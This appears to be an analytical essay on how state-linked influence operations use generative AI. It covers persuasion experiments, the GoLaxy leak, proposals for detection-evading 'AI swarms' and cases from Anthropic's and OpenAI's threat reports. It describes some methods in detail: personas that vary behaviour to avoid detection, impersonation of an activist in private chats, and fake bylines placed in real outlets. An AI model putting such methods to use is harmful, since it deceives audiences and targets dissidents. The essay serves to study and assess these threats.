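The 2026 edition covers the year to June and has no separate section on influence operations in its contents list (Microsoft, 2026). In its overview of the report, Microsoft worries that as synthetic content becomes harder to recognise, people may become easier to manipulate and less willing to trust legitimate sources. That harm wouldn't require any single operation to win a following.

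### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. She treats their effect on public opinion as a separate, open question, although the two claims are often merged. DiResta is not a habitual sceptic, since she helped write the January 2023 forecast.

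The best field evidence on production comes from *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University. They studied DCWeekly, a Russia-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. After the switch, the site published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the switch to 880 American adults and found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive and credible as the older ones.

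This is good evidence that a real propaganda outlet could produce much more without its articles getting worse, though not that they got better. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other changes at the site, such as extra money or staff, but the timing makes AI the most likely explanation for much of the increase.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. The team measured how far participants' views moved across 19 language models and 707 issues. Training the models to persuade increased the average shift in opinion by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive methods worked by having the models make many factual claims,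 but they also made those claims less accurate.

Both sides can cite these results. They show that a determined operator could make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without waiting for a bigger model. But tailoring messages to individuals made only a small difference, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023.

Neither study measured reach, because the researchers in both assigned people to see the material. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a fake account on X first has to get a stranger to answer. The experiments are evidence of what might happen once an operator has someone's attention, which the operators in most of Graphika's cases never got.

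### GoLaxy and the argument about AI swarms

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that works closely with the government, was working on that problem. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that August that the documents show a system that collects people's social media profiles and creates artificial personas, which adapt their messages to different audiences. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency who now works at Vanderbilt, said operators could develop and deliver propaganda at a speed and scale "that we've never seen before".

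GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios couldn't verify the documents. The documents allegedly show the firm using its personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election, but the DeepSeek reasoning model said to power them came out a year after the vote, so any earlier campaign must have used something less capable. The profiles of politicians show an interest in targeting them, but not that the firm influenced anyone.

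Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's reply that they had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign was reasonable in November 2025. Graphika would have said the same if the system worked as advertised, since the Vanderbilt researchers described content designed to avoid detection. But people could defend any claim about a secret campaign this way, so the argument justifies looking harder but doesn't show that the campaign exists.

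In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case that the failures of past influence operations may not predict future ones. They start from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute the campaign's limited reach to its reliance on human labour, blunt messages and slow learning, and argue that language models remove those limits.

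Schroeder and colleagues use "swarm" to mean a group of AI agents that run many personas and coordinate with one another. The agents would map who talks to whom, join a community and learn its slang. They would post different things at different times, because most detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike. They would also test many versions of a message and spread the one that got the best response across the network. Members of the community would then hear the same opinion from what seemed to be dozens of independent people. Schroeder and colleagues expect this false impression of agreement to influence people more than any single post, since people often judge what is reasonable by what their peers appear to think.

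They concede that field experiments have found modest changes in attitudes, if any, and that a swarm can't improve without measurable feedback. The second concession matters for Graphika's cases because an operation whose replies come mostly from its own accounts has almost nothing to learn from. It needs some real audience before it can start improving. A shortage of labour may not have been the main obstacle in 2016 either. If most of the content reached a small group who were already receptive, a larger staff might simply have sent that group more of it. A2Z, the operation that praised Azerbaijan's government, used a chatbot instead of a large staff of trolls and still gained hardly any followers.

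### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published nine recent influence cases in September 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) rates most of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Main uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Four |
| LKM Company, French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
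| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for voter targeting and fake accounts | Two |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | No rating |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas | Three |
| Supporter of the Awami League, Bangladesh | Batches of invented news stories | Three |
| Network tied to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonation, profiles of individuals | Two |
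| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Dossiers, front organisation, UN testimony | Three |

Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, which is consistent with Graphika's findings. But Anthropic can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still planning it, and it stopped several before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low engagement. The operators also weren't using Anthropic's strongest models.

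LKM published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, backed by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but attracted little response. In the Central African operation, a Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to prepare material that was broadcast daily on Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station reportedly founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. The station already had a transmitter and a place in local media, so its audience can't be attributed to AI, and Anthropic gives no listening figures. Still, the operator used Claude for scripts, employment contracts and scoring staff, work that would normally take several people. Saving that labor is immediately useful to someone who already controls distribution.

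The MEK network came closest to what Schroeder and colleagues describe. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. Several operators shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, so it could keep working without someone directing every session. A human committee still approved material, so the network was well short of an independent swarm. But private conversations leave no public likes or shares, and a Category Two rating doesn't measure whether those contacts believed what they read.

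Anthropic's account of the Emirati case is harder to interpret. In its list of trends, the company refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says only that the operator wrote testimony intended for two speakers, and that it can't confirm whether any reached its intended audience. If the speakers did deliver it, AI-written propaganda could reach diplomats even if the operation had no social media followers.

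Chatbots may give operators another way to reach people without building a following. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, had warned in February that language models occasionally link directly to material from foreign operations. Someone who gets a false claim from a chatbot may never see the original post and is likely to trust the chatbot more than an unknown account.

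## What low engagement can and cannot show

Both sides mostly accept that the operations Graphika studied got few likes, shares and comments. They disagree about whether views alone should count as reach, how many operations escape researchers' notice, and whether better content would have drawn a bigger audience.

### Views without comments

Shadow Play is some evidence against the view that nobody watches AI propaganda. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, exposed the network in 2023. Its 30 or more YouTube channels had used AI voiceovers and stock pictures to produce over 4,500 video essays, many about China's supposed lead over the United States in technology and trade. The channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still concluded that the videos had failed to gain organic engagement, because some had no comments and the comments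 on others probably came from fake accounts.

There is a good case for their reading, because operators who fake comments may well buy views too, and an audience of that size would normally leave some trace, even if only complaints. Telegram users who encountered the bots in Graphika's *"OrdinAIry People"* study did complain.

Most people who watch a video never comment on it, and an operator might add fake comments to a video that real people are watching. Views from real users also count as authentic engagement, so Graphika's judgement depends on inferring from the comments who was behind the views. If the totals cover the same videos, the average was about 27,000 views each. Having no comments would be very suspicious for a video with half a million views but ordinary for one with 2,000. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy don't say which kind they found. Their evidence shows that no lively community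 formed around the channels, but not that nobody watched. YouTube could probably tell from its own records whether real people did.

The number of people an operation influences equals the number it reaches multiplied by the share it persuades. The illustrative examples below assume that the content persuades one viewer in 1,000 and that each real viewer of Shadow Play watched ten videos.

| Illustrative example | People reached | People influenced |
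|---|---|---|
| A video with 300 views, each from a different person | 300 | Fewer than one |
| Shadow Play, if 1% of its views were real | 120,000 | 120 |
| Shadow Play, if all its views were real | 12 million | 12,000 |

A video with 300 viewers would win over only three people even if it were ten times as persuasive. Very low reach therefore limits what an operation can achieve. For Shadow Play, the estimate varies a hundredfold depending on something outsiders can't check, and the actual share of viewers persuaded is also unknown.

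The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found a much larger audience for similar material. Its *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes 26 channels in English and Russian that imitated news outlets. They used synthetic voices, and five had AI newsreaders. Many videos summarised real news, but the channels mixed in invented events. One channel falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2025, then switched to Ukraine at about the same time.

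The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and almost two million subscribers. One channel accounted for over a billion of the views, while the smallest had 13 subscribers. Some were years old, the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone turned them into content farms in 2025. If so, the lifetime totals may include views of older, unrelated videos. DFRLab doesn't report a check for bought views either, so its view total is open to the same doubts as Shadow Play's.

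DFRLab did not identify who ran the channels. It thinks they were built to farm views, and it saw advertisements on the videos but couldn't establish whether the operators earned anything from the ads. Without a known sponsor or political aim, the network is hard to call an influence operation. Operators who only want views can switch to whatever people are watching, while propagandists have to keep pushing a message that viewers may not want.

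Even so, the case makes it harder to argue that people will always ignore AI slop. The videos had faults that Graphika treats as signs of failure, including garbled banners and chatbot text left in the descriptions, yet some drew millions of views. DFRLab thinks YouTube's recommendations helped some channels reach many people who hadn't subscribed. A state could copy the method or buy a channel that already has an audience.

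### Operations that researchers miss

All these figures come from networks that somebody found, and clumsy operations are easier to find, a problem known as detection bias. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe their cases as a representative sample of documented operations, so the sample does not show what undocumented ones look like. They also note that researchers can easily spot signs of fakery in the sites and accounts behind AI slop. Analysts who look for leftover prompts and watermarked faces will mostly catch operators careless enough to leave them. The finding that operators use AI badly may therefore partly reflect how researchers search.

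OpenAI is also limited because it can see only what people do with its own models. In February 2026, it described a campaign that had apparently gone ahead without them. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it.

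Other reports the user pasted in described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". One claimed that 300 operators worked on it in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports also mentioned thousands of fake accounts and experiments with locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, and someone writing for superiors may exaggerate. OpenAI did find online posts that matched several of the claims, but its models didn't appear to have generated them. If the user had done the paperwork without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had no prompts to investigate.

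But this rare look inside a hidden programme also gives sceptics some of their best evidence. By the user's account, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had no more than four views each. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Operators have little reason to understate their results to their bosses, so even a large staff with its own AI models seems to have had trouble finding an audience.

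Much of the programme, though, was meant to stop Chinese dissidents from speaking rather than to reach an audience. The user claimed that they had provoked one of them, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints had any effect, but when it checked in late November, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up imitations instead. The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

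The number of likes on the abusive replies is almost no evidence of whether the campaign worked. A campaign of this kind succeeds if one person posts less, and it may not need to reach anyone else. The user's reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, cut back their activity or given up altogether. OpenAI took these claims seriously but couldn't verify them all, and Hui was still posting at the end of November. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The reports mention using AI to monitor and profile targets and, once, to fake screenshots in support of a complaint, but people can harass and impersonate others without it.

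Sceptics can reply that an operation with mass reach is hard to hide, because anyone who reaches millions of voters will also reach journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns. Researchers are therefore unlikely to have overlooked an AI campaign with an enormous public following. But they may not know who is behind a campaign they have seen. The channels DFRLab described had well over a billion views and no known owner. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) gives another example. In March 2026, Lupa Media reported on a false TikTok video about Ecuadorians being recruited to fight for Ukraine, but OpenAI didn't publicly link the claim to a Russian operation until October. The sceptics' argument is weaker still for campaigns aimed at a few hundred exiles or a few dozen editors.

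### What carries the content

Ben Nimmo said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that operators would struggle if they couldn't put their content in front of people in a way that seemed credible. OpenAI later found something close to an experiment on this point.

The case, which OpenAI calls Fish Food, involved ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular came from an account with 827 followers and had 57 views. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

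The comparison is useful because the same model wrote all the posts from the same instructions, but it covers only six posts, and their wording differed. The bigger account had more than 700 times as many followers, but its post got more than 2,600 times as many views, so something else probably helped, perhaps the wording, the timing or a share by another large account. Since AI wrote all six posts, the comparison can't show whether a human would have done better. Still, the gap in views is far larger than the effect of training in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the best training made chatbots only about one and a half times as persuasive.

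The people behind Fish Food seem to have known which services were valuable. The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

Operators without a large following can reach an audience through news outlets. In the same February report, OpenAI described No Bell, an operation probably based in Russia that used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics. Many of them appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's largest known Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but the operation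 was rated at the low end of Category Four because African news sites published its articles.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two more campaigns that got into real media. Lautman (2026) noted in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that one of them, a Russian operation in Latin America called Dark Clark, was the first that OpenAI rated Category Five.

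That rating came from a strange chain of events. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place, and that after a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban for Bandera's open supporters.

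A politician's response is enough for Category Five, however many people saw the story. Press accounts of the case don't say that ChatGPT wrote the email to the schools, and anyone could have written such an email without it. According to NPR, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content. Some of the operators' reports took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims of success at face value.

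Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators used ChatGPT to create forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Johnson describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. Fakes like this are the best evidence that AI contributed to Dark Clark's reach, although they made up a minority of the work NPR describes.

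The operation's most elaborate project, the Social Research Center, relied on people. It claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Posing as a woman called Mia Clark, the operators hired local researchers and paid their salaries. OpenAI found more than 60 published articles, many of them original research by staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut, much as other people do, and that this had helped get them caught. A team that wrote its own reports without AI might still be operating.

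AI played a more important part in Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign in the same OpenAI report. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles. NPR cites NBC News's finding that one of these outlets, the British-based Middle East Monitor, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. A fake author also appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, but this is a much weaker example because anyone can post there without review.

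Linvill thought that AI had saved the Iranians time and also given them English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he believed a similar operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. This complicates the claim that AI solves only the problem of production. An editor may reject a badly written article, so better writing can help an operator reach the outlet's readers.

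The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. An analyst who counted only that engagement would have dismissed the whole campaign and missed the articles.

| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What carried the content | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | Wrote batches of posts | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | High Three |
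| No Bell | Wrote articles and posts | African news sites | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Improved articles and wrote pitches | Small and medium online outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Wrote comments | Social media accounts | Two |
| Dark Clark | Mostly internal reports, plus some fakes | Schools, news outlets and a front organisation | Five |

According to OpenAI, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. It also said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The difference in reach is plausible, but the ratings can't prove it, because a media pickup puts an operation in Category Four whether or not anyone reads the article. According to Antoniuk, one outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million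 Facebook followers, yet the articles often drew little reaction. Readership figures from the outlets would be better evidence. Middle East Monitor has taken down the fake authors' pages and did not respond to NPR's request for comment.
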